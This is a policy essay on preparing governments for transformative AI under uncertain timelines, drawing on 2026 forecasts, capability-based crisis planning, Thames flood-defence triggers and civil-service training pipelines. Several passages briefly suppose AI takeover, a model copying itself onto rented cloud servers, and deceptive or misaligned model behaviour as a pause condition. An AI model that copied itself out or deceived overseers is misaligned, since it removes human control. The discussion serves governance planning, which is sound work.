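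He also saw a reason people might neglect the early scenario. If it has a 1% chance of happening, in 99 cases out of 100 those who spent twenty years preparing for it will look as if they wasted their time.

The logarithmic assumption suits only research problems of unknown difficulty. Engineers know roughly what a flood barrier will cost, and half a barrier gives little protection, so the timing rule is a better guide for a capability like that.

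### Ord's case for planning on a broad distribution

Dividing the future into early and late is a simplification. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord argued that planners should use the whole range of plausible dates. His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation drastically, was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That leaves a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within 3 years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 100 years or never arrives.

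He had two reasons for such a wide range. Informed people disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that nearly all of the others are wrong. Many forecasters are also very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, had a median of 2030 at the time for AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across a large set of questions about AI, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

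A minister could abuse this advice by picking whichever plausible date is most convenient. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't until the change is already happening.

Ord's own example of acting under this uncertainty is a book project of about five years. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book would therefore arrive in time in four cases out of five and keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. A project that takes *T* years keeps, on the same reasoning:

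share of value kept = 1 − probability that transformative AI arrives within *T* years

An 80% share is enough to keep many slow projects competitive, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI. But he acknowledged that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, which makes direct work more valuable today, sometimes by more than the deadline effect.

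A worked example in *Timelines to what?* shows how sensitive such choices are to timing. It compares taking a policy job in January 2027 with first spending two years on a master's degree, then being 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, since seven years of ordinary work match five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. The example then replaces the arrival date with an estimate of when the important decisions about AI will be made, with 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% afterwards. Through 2036, the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, against 15 + 45 = 60 without it.

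The last step gives triple weight to work before 2029, on the grounds that the problem is more neglected now and that the companies and leaders involved are easier to identify. The degree then loses clearly. The author admits that the weights may be quite wrong. A weight of only 1.2 produces a tie (15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63), so the choice depends on whether a year of work now is worth more or less than 1.2 years of work later, and nobody can estimate that ratio so precisely.

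### Which long investments survive the 2026 forecasts

Forecasts have changed a lot since Ord wrote in March. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed.

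The sharp change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

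Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. Simple extrapolations then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods overlap, and two rely on people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

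The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected much slower change. The institute surveyed them in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

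The two groups were forecasting different things. An AI company could automate its own research years before AI could cheaply replace professionals in every office occupation. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that more than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. A gap that long would give a labour ministry time to prepare for unemployment, but it would not help an agency worried about losing control of AI, because that could begin inside one company.

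The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours, so AI had nearly reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months to go. We can't judge from one short-term forecast how wrong a forecast for 2050 is, but this result is a reason not to plan on that date alone.

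Ord's formula gives very different answers for a ten-year investment that starts at the end of 2026, depending on the forecast. On the panel's figures, the chance of the milestone by 2039 is roughly 80% × 25% = 20%, so the investment keeps more than 80% of its value. On Ord's March distribution, it keeps a little over half. The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028, so unless development slows, the investment keeps at most 35–65% of its value after just the first year or so.

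These percentages assume that an investment produces nothing until it is complete, which is truer of some investments than others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians and a stronger AI safety community in China as examples that need many years. They make sense on the panel's forecast and, though worth less, on Ord's, but do little if the crucial events come in 2027. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly thinks that building career credentials and enlarging the safety community suit medium and long timelines, while policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short ones. He expects US government policy work to matter on nearly all timelines.

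Investments that produce something every year are the safest choice when the timing of a risk is uncertain. A testing unit can examine current models while its staff gain seniority, and trainees can do useful work in a department from their first months. Contacts between officials in rival governments can help in a crisis next year and become more valuable with time. Emergency planning that also covers floods and pandemics is worth having whenever AI arrives.

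The right balance also depends on who is investing. In Forethought's rough model, a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, partly because power is less likely to end up in very few hands. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do that, since they can start immediately. Funders probably cannot, because a field short of trained people cannot spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year.

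### Which problems can wait for better AI

AI may also be able to do some of the preparation itself. If a future system could solve a problem in an afternoon, years of human work on it now would be wasted. An extreme version of this view holds that only alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, needs attention today. Its reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and nothing else would matter, while people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else.

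In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some problems. A chemist who searches by hand for new drugs will have little lasting effect if AI soon speeds up the search enormously. They would also leave most preparation for advanced nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in it. But they give four reasons why some work should not wait.

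One reason to do some work now is that a problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI could later advise on restoring the balance of power, but the group would control that AI.

The chance to deal with a problem may also close before the problem arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and such norms can last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and people take years to learn. Politicians and chief executives stay in post for years, so early choices affect who will be in charge when the problem arrives.

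Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one of them has superintelligent AI, it has no reason to agree to such a split.

Finally, early work can determine when help from AI arrives, who receives it and what kind of advice the AI gives. Procurement or data-privacy rules may prevent officials from using the best systems at the critical moment, or officials may not trust the advice. A government can change those rules and train its staff now. Developers can also decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a minister or challenge them.

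This test changes the list of slow investments that 80,000 Hours drew up in 2015. AI can already help write concrete policy proposals, and will probably do more of that work. It cannot give a civil servant ten years of working relationships with colleagues, or make two governments trust each other. A planner who expects powerful AI should therefore move effort from producing documents towards people, agreements and the authority to act.

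Unfinished research may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can direct future AIs that do research towards a promising line of work. Without it, people would rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies to knowledge that somebody has written down, and it depends on the AI doing the research honestly and on people being able to check it.

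### Has the time for long preparation already gone?

The most serious objection to long-term preparation is that AI may leave no time for it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a ten-year training programme that begins today could finish about nine years too late, and it would take capable people away from the emergency. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow development first, and they want an international agreement to follow.

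The case for investing in growth weakens most when little time is left. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 in ten years, but by at most 1.25 in one. With only a year left, it would be hard to justify moving an experienced alignment researcher into recruitment.

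There is a serious chance of disaster in 2027, but also a serious chance that it comes later or not at all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case events take longer. Forecasts also change, which is another reason to keep a fallback. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report, and new evidence could move it back.

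A pause in AI development would make long preparation more useful because it would give institutions more time. Governments would need inspectors to check whether companies were complying, negotiators to hold an agreement together, and researchers to make use of the extra years. The people who most urgently demand a pause therefore have good reason to want governments to build some of that capacity now.

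Important decisions may also continue after the first major milestone. *Timelines to what?* uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives about even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031 but expects decisions made after 2036 to account for 40% of the total importance of AI decisions. A ten-year programme would not help if humans lost control early, but if they keep control, they will still have to govern what they have built.

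Preparing only for the emergency is also risky. Ord worries that if years pass without transformation, the public and politicians will treat warnings about AI as discredited, and those who gave them will have less influence when it matters. An agency can limit the damage by publishing a range of dates and saying in advance that the later ones are quite possible.

None of these replies justifies a programme that will produce nothing for ten years and is useful only if AI arrives after that. A government that wants to bet on a late arrival should first pay for what it would need if AI arrived next year. For a training scheme, that could mean working out which tasks its current trainees could take over within six months, and hiring experienced people for the rest.

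## How to choose capabilities and set triggers under uncertainty

A government that has decided how much to spend early still has to choose which capabilities to build. The usual method is to predict which risk is most likely or most harmful and prepare for that one. The alternative is to first build the capabilities that would help in many different futures, and agree in advance what change in the world will trigger work on the rest.

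### Predicting one future or preparing for many

If the forecast is good, institutions can prepare for a specific crisis, as an engineer who knows how high a once-in-a-century flood will reach can design a wall for it. Such preparation works badly when the crisis differs from the scenario, as British officials with plans for a flu pandemic found when COVID-19 arrived.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government can afford one of two programmes. A specialised programme would prevent 90% of the damage in the future that officials predict, but only 10% in any other. A general programme would prevent 50% whatever happens. If the damage is equally large in every future, and *p* is the probability that the prediction is right, the specialised programme prevents on average:

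0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

This comes to 50% when *p* is 50%, so the specialised programme is better only if officials are more than 50% confident in their prediction. At 20% confidence it prevents 26% of the damage on average, and at 70% it prevents 66%. If nobody can tell whether 20% or 70% is more accurate, officials can't use the formula to choose between the programmes, but the general programme still prevents half the damage.

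Researchers use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how much each outcome matters. In a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty, analysts test a plan against many futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably well in most of them. Officials then watch for changes that would call for another revision.

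*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, sets out to apply these methods to AI. It reports that the methods have influenced American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. It argues that it is easier to work out what a government would need in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. For example, nobody can say how likely an unreleased AI model is to copy itself onto rented cloud servers, but officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom they should consult and what legal powers they would need to shut it down.

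### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues start with four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. They describe each class along three axes, each with two possible values. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. The three axes give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the most severe when several fit. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but they report 28 in one place and 29 in another.

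The axes are meant to keep planners from choosing scenarios that are all variations on their current worries. In the United States, 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios used by the Federal Emergency Management Agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Someone still has to choose the axes, so some bias remains, but critics can see that choice.

Planners then write each capability as a function and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for instance, make up the capability to contain AI systems that are already in use. The team's list has 65 of these pairs. For every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability:

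- Is it applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time without specific preparation?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it, because there is no realistic substitute?

They also score its effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (enough to change the course of the crisis) and its externalities from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm to others).

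The answers depend on when the government acts, so raters go through each scenario in time order. They look for the earliest point at which the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could reach its target. Suppose a model copies itself on Monday, its developer tells the government on Wednesday, and investigators identify the cloud provider on Thursday. Raters would judge a shutdown order as of Thursday. If copies would start spreading abroad on Sunday, raters would assess deployability by asking whether officials could improvise the order by Saturday. A government that would first have to pass a law could not, so it needs to prepare the power beforehand.

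A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities by counting the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

| Rule | Conditions a capability has to meet in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 |
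| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, in an existential scenario |

None of these rules requires a probability for any scenario, but the method still involves some judgement about likelihood. When every scenario counts equally, a library with eight cyber scenarios and two biological ones gives cyber four times the weight. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that adding explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid.

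An expensive capability can score well, because it gets the lowest externality score if its only costs are money and effort. A finance ministry would still have to compare prices before calling a measure "no-regret", meaning worth having in nearly every future.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves, covering 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each of those at most twice. Their results therefore serve to demonstrate the method, and they say they are not strongly committed to the particular rankings.

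Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions met the conditions in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems led with 32%. Coordination seems to help in many crises but not often to settle them. Containment can be decisive, though in fewer crises than coordination helps in.

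The team suggests that a government could act before agreeing on its attitude to risk if most rules keep producing the same ranking. This is plausible for coordination, but the rules agree partly because all five require an effectiveness score of at least 2, which favors any capability that raters consider useful.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged up to 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government that had built 11 of those 12 might still fail. Even having all 12 might not be enough. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If each worked 99% of the time, that would rise to 89%.

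That calculation takes "indispensable" literally, and the real requirement may be less strict. The definition counts a capability as necessary if another necessary measure depends on it, which raises the number of necessary capabilities. A yes-or-no answer also hides the difference between a response that fails completely and one that arrives a week late. Still, the result is a useful warning against buying the cheapest half of a list and assuming it provides half the protection.

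Improvisation looked less promising for less familiar threats. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Governments already have laboratories, public health agencies and cyber security centres that can do some of the work on biological and cyber threats. The capabilities that only existential scenarios required all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

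A fuller study that rated 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios on all five questions would take 9,100 judgements from each rater. Mengesha and colleagues think AI raters could do some of this work, once someone has checked them against human experts. More raters would not fix every weakness, because even experts can only make informed guesses where no state has ever acted. The scenarios also lean towards rapid AI progress. The team found that each scenario fitted at least two of the five possible worlds the British government had described for 2030, but few fitted the one called "Slow Burn".

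Some recommendations to governments take so little effort that they are worth following even on weak evidence. These include naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking now which contacts at AI companies, equipment suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response.

### The British capabilities assessment

Britain already checks its general emergency capabilities in a similar way. In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities against its reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, the Cabinet Office also set up a dedicated red team to challenge the results. A separate assessment of local emergency planners has covered evacuation, fuel shortages, water supplies, cyber attacks and floods, and has helped departments find gaps between national and local plans.

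The national capabilities assessment is a clear improvement on ranking risks and leaving each department to prepare. It can show a minister that two counties are relying on the same rescue boats, which a ranking of flooding as a serious risk would not. The assessment is internal, though, so outsiders cannot check which capabilities are weak or whether departments have fixed them.

It is also limited by its scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current British route for preparing for an acute AI crisis, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. But officials cannot discover that they lack a way to contain an AI system if no scenario requires one. The team found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments need between them. The government is reviewing its risk assessment method and considering several scenarios for each risk, which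 may help. Changes are due from 2027.

The scenarios need regular replacement. In the United States, according to Mengesha and colleagues, planning scenarios written in the mid-2000s kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### Keeping options open on the Thames

After choosing capabilities, institutions still have to decide when to pay for the expensive ones. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left that question out of their method. Flood planners have a well-developed approach to it called adaptive pathways. They set out several sequences of measures, choose what is needed now, and keep later choices open until a date or a measurement forces a decision.

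Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods, is a leading example. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with partners in 2012. The agency's review of the plan's first decade, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), put the number of people behind the defences at 1.42 million and the value of their homes at £321 billion.

Future sea level is a good example of deep uncertainty. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projected a rise of 0.4–0.6 metres around Britain by 2100 and 1.2–1.8 metres by 2300. In a reasonable worst case with unstable ice sheets, the rise by 2300 was more than 15 metres. Defences built only for the central projection could leave London exposed, but building for the worst case now would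 be extremely expensive.

The plan deals with this uncertainty by fixing the heights of the defences and letting the dates move. If the sea rises faster than expected, a wall has to reach the same height sooner. The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of defences, closures of the Thames Barrier and the number of people at risk. It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

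The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the barrier's long-term future. They include upgrading the present barrier, adding areas of marsh to store flood water, and building a new barrier further downstream. Four have very similar balances of cost and benefit. A more elaborate barrier, with locks and a second set of gates, is too expensive to justify on current projections, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. Until it chooses, it plans to secure the right to the land that each option needs. Some of that land will prove unnecessary, but if the agency doesn't secure it, new housing could be built there and rule out an option.

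The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows how the first full review changed the timetable. The other dates below come from the agency's 2021 review and its current guidance.

| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
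| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option operating | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

Lead times need regular review, as sea levels do. The agency moved the decision on the barrier ten years earlier to allow more time for planning and approval, but kept the same date for having it ready. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

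The upstream deadline moved because of how often the barrier has to close. Walls upstream protect against ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when a higher tide threatens to overtop them. As the sea rises, it will have to close more often, and above an average of 50 closures a year there is too little time to maintain it. Higher walls would let more tides pass safely without a closure. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh simulate future closures under different sea levels, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flows. Their results helped bring the upstream deadline forward by 15 years.

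The record of actual closures would have been a poor trigger. The barrier closed 50 times in the exceptional winter of 2013–14, so a rule based on a single year would have triggered action too early. Yet waiting for a proven trend would have meant not acting by 2020, because the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures up to then. The agency instead used the projected average, which depends on a model but avoids both problems.

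Even with a good review process, officials can discover a problem late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher upstream walls. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build, and the official timetable allows for this, with a decision in 2040 and a new barrier in 2070. If construction takes the full 30 years, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020.

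Thirty years is a believable lead time, since the existing barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the 1953 flood that led to it. The earlier replacement dates are officials' views reported in the press, and the agency's published deadline is still 2070. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some in the agency doubt whether the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. If they are right, London may need a new barrier sooner, and tide gauges would not detect the reason.

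### Where to set a trigger

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. For a danger that grows at a steady rate, the calculation is:

trigger level = level at which the defence is needed − annual change × lead time

Suppose a town needs a new flood defence by the time the sea has risen 0.9 metres, and building it takes 20 years. If the sea rises 10 mm a year, it will rise 0.2 metres during construction, so the town has to decide to build when the rise reaches 0.7 metres. If the rate doubles to 20 mm a year, the sea will rise 0.4 metres during construction, and the trigger for that decision falls to 0.5 metres.

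If the town keeps the 0.7-metre trigger after the rate has doubled, it will have 10 years to finish work that takes 20. If it uses 0.5 metres and the rate stays at 10 mm a year, the defence will be ready 20 years before anyone needs it. To choose between the triggers, the town has to compare the cost of building early with the damage from 10 years without protection. For a large city, the lower trigger will often be better.

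The town should set its trigger using the rate of sea level rise it expects during construction. On the Thames, sea level rose about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, or roughly 0.1 metres in total. The agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which leaves about 1.05 metres for the remaining 82 years, an average of almost 13 mm a year. A planner who used the past rate would set the trigger far too late if that scenario came true.

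The trigger should also allow for the time it takes to notice the rise and decide what to do. If officials check the sea level only every five years, it could pass the trigger just after a check. At 10 mm a year, the trigger should therefore be 0.65 metres instead of 0.7. Preparing in advance allows a higher trigger. If the town has already bought the land and completed the designs, construction might take only 12 years. Even at 20 mm a year, the town could then wait until the sea level reached 0.66 metres before starting to build, and by then it would know much more about how high to build.

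### If-then commitments on AI

AI companies and governments have tried to apply the same logic to dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments that set out in advance the safeguards a developer must have if its model reaches a particular dangerous capability. The developer would delay deployment if necessary. For instance, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would need strong protection against theft and misuse before releasing it.

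Capability triggers let people who disagree about dates agree on a condition. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year and someone who expects one in 2045 can sign the same commitment. These triggers also avoid imposing expensive restrictions on models too weak to need them.

However, a commitment of this kind requires the safeguards to be in place once the capability exists, so work on them has to start earlier. If they take a year to build, the developer needs an earlier warning level, just as the town has to decide before the sea reaches 0.9 metres.

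AI capabilities may grow by multiplication, which makes the warning level harder to set. Suppose a test score doubles every six months and the danger begins at 16. A safeguard that takes a year needs a trigger at 4, two doublings earlier. If the score starts doubling every three months, the trigger falls to 1. In general:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If a capability takes five years to build and the measured risk doubles every six months, the trigger has to be set at about a thousandth of the danger level. At that level, a test probably couldn't distinguish an early sign of danger from noise. Triggers therefore suit quick measures, such as restricting access to a model. Work on slower ones, such as training inspectors or creating new legal powers, usually has to begin before a test can detect danger.

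Governments also need their own commitments. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the companies' thresholds trigger only the companies' measures. Those thresholds do not determine who in government will check the test result, order a company to act, or contain the damage if it refuses.

### How triggers fail

People can disagree about whether a condition has been met, especially if its wording is loose. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for pausing AI development that a cautious person might have written in 2020. One is that AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post argues that AI models have now met or nearly met all the conditions, so companies should pause.

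The argument has an obvious weakness, because its author chose the conditions after seeing what happened. "What looks like deceptive behavior" could also cover a trivial lie by a weak model. But the post identifies a real problem, which is that if nobody writes a threshold down, each new capability can seem ordinary by the time it arrives, and people keep moving the threshold. A usable trigger names the test, the score, the person who certifies the result and the action that follows. It also needs a default for unclear results, or a company could avoid the trigger by running inconclusive tests.

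Some indicators are hard to measure or go unmeasured. On the Thames, most river flows had increased over 30 years, but they vary so much naturally that the Environment Agency could not tell whether the change would last. It also had to cancel a survey of public attitudes to flooding because of COVID-19. Better data changed even the baseline for sea level, and a new baseline can move a deadline when the sea itself has not changed. In AI testing, a model may also be capable of something nobody has thought to test. A fixed review date is a useful backstop for poorly measured dangers, because somebody then has to look at the risk even if no trigger has been reached.

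A trigger also needs someone with the authority to act on it. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. In much of London, an Act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected defence and recover the cost from the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to force an owner to maintain a defence.

Voluntary AI commitments are weaker still, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. They note that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. This condition protects a company from stopping alone, but it also means that a dangerous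 test result may not be enough to trigger a slowdown. A government could reduce the competitive pressure by applying one threshold to every developer, but it would need its own testers and the legal power to enforce it.

Finally, a danger can grow so fast that no trigger leaves enough time to respond. If an AI system could go from harmless to dangerous in three months, a government that needs two years to pass a shutdown law can either slow AI development or pass the law, recruit testers and establish contacts with cloud providers before any test shows danger. A trigger would then be needed only for steps that officials can take in days, such as issuing the shutdown order.

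## How to train people and place them years ahead

A minister can sign a shutdown order in minutes but needs advice from people who understand the danger, and those people may take 15 years to reach a senior post. Planners can identify the posts that will matter, work out how many beginners they must recruit to fill them, and then decide how to choose, train, place and keep those recruits.

### From future posts to a number of recruits

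Institutions can work out which posts they need by listing the decisions that somebody will have to make. In an AI emergency, one official would have to judge whether a test result is alarming, another whether the law allows a shutdown, and a third what to tell other governments. Flood defence needs engineers, but also planners who can keep a site free for a barrier that nobody will build for decades.

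If a department could find a good candidate for a post within six months, it doesn't need to prepare people for that post years ahead. For other posts, it can estimate how many years of preparation people need by looking at the careers of those who hold similar posts today. It should separate the years they spent learning from the years they spent waiting for a vacancy, because a government can shorten the wait by promoting people faster.

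Most recruits will leave before they become senior, so the department has to take on far more people than it will eventually need:

entrants = senior posts ÷ (*r*^*t* × *p*)

Here *r* is the share of staff who stay each year, *t* is the number of years, and *p* is the share of those remaining at the end who have reached a senior post. Suppose a government wants 40 senior officials in 15 years and keeps 92% of the group each year. After 15 years, 28.6% remain (0.92¹⁵). If one in four of those is senior, 7.2% of the original entrants have reached senior posts, so the government needs to start with about 560 entrants.

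| Change to one assumption | Entrants needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 559 |
| 95% stay each year | 345 |
| 88% stay each year | 1,089 |
| One in three of those remaining is senior | 419 |
| One in five of those remaining is senior | 699 |
| Senior posts take 10 years to reach | 368 |
| Senior posts take 20 years to reach | 848 |

Annual retention matters most, because any error in it compounds 15 times. If retention falls from 92% to 88%, the number of entrants needed nearly doubles. The promotion rate would have to fall from 25% to 13% to have the same effect.

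Retention is also hard to predict. According to APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), the number of physical scientists in the US federal government fell by 8% between 1998 and 2024, then by 12% in a single year. Government Executive (2026) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lost about a quarter of its staff. If a quarter of the group in the example left in one year instead of 8%, the government would end up with 33 senior officials instead of 40. A loss late in the programme would leave no time to train replacements from scratch.

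A government that recruits people at several stages of their careers can correct a bad forecast along the way. People who join in mid-career and need only seven more years have less time to leave, so 287 of them would produce the same 40 officials, though they cost more to hire.

### Choosing and training the recruits

A programme can easily select people who are unsuited to the work. In 2009 the California Council on Science and Technology began placing scientists with doctorates in the offices of state legislators. Alberts (2025), who supported the scheme from the start, says the early interviews resembled oral examinations on the candidates' research. They selected excellent scientists, but a few struggled in the legislature, where advisers have to work quickly on unfamiliar subjects and take direction from people whose politics they may not share.

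Over the first five years, the council changed its selection criteria. Selectors now look first for leadership potential, then for communication and collaboration, commitment to the programme's mission, ability to benefit from the fellowship and, last, scientific and technical ability.

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, has almost the opposite priorities. For its main experimental track in summer 2026, it gave research skills 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15% (MATS, 2026). That weighting may suit people who will mostly run experiments, but a ministry that used it to choose policy advisers would probably repeat California's mistake.

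How far recruits should specialise depends on how confident planners are about the danger. The CDC founded its Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, partly out of fear of a biological attack. It gave young doctors two years of training in investigating outbreaks. In 1955 its officers helped trace polio cases to vaccine that contained live virus. Training only in the agents an enemy might use would have prepared them less well for that work.

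Someone who joins in 2027 and will be senior in 2042 should first learn how a government makes decisions and how to judge evidence, and add a specialism later, rather than spend five years mastering the AI models of 2027. The exception is subjects that take many years to learn, such as coastal engineering or microbiology, which people have to start early.

Training can also teach scientists about government or officials about research. California gives its scientists a month's course on legislation, budgets and communication before they start work, while Britain's Policy Insights Unit (2026) helps serving civil servants research a question with an academic expert. Earlier participants reported more confidence dealing with research. Working with an expert this way may help an official with ten years of contacts become a good judge of AI evidence, though probably not a good AI tester.

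### What the evidence shows about each route

Fellowships have the strongest evidence, because researchers have compared fellows with finalists who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public-sector programmes, none of which specialises in AI or climate change. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap later narrowed but lasted at least eight years from the start of the programme.

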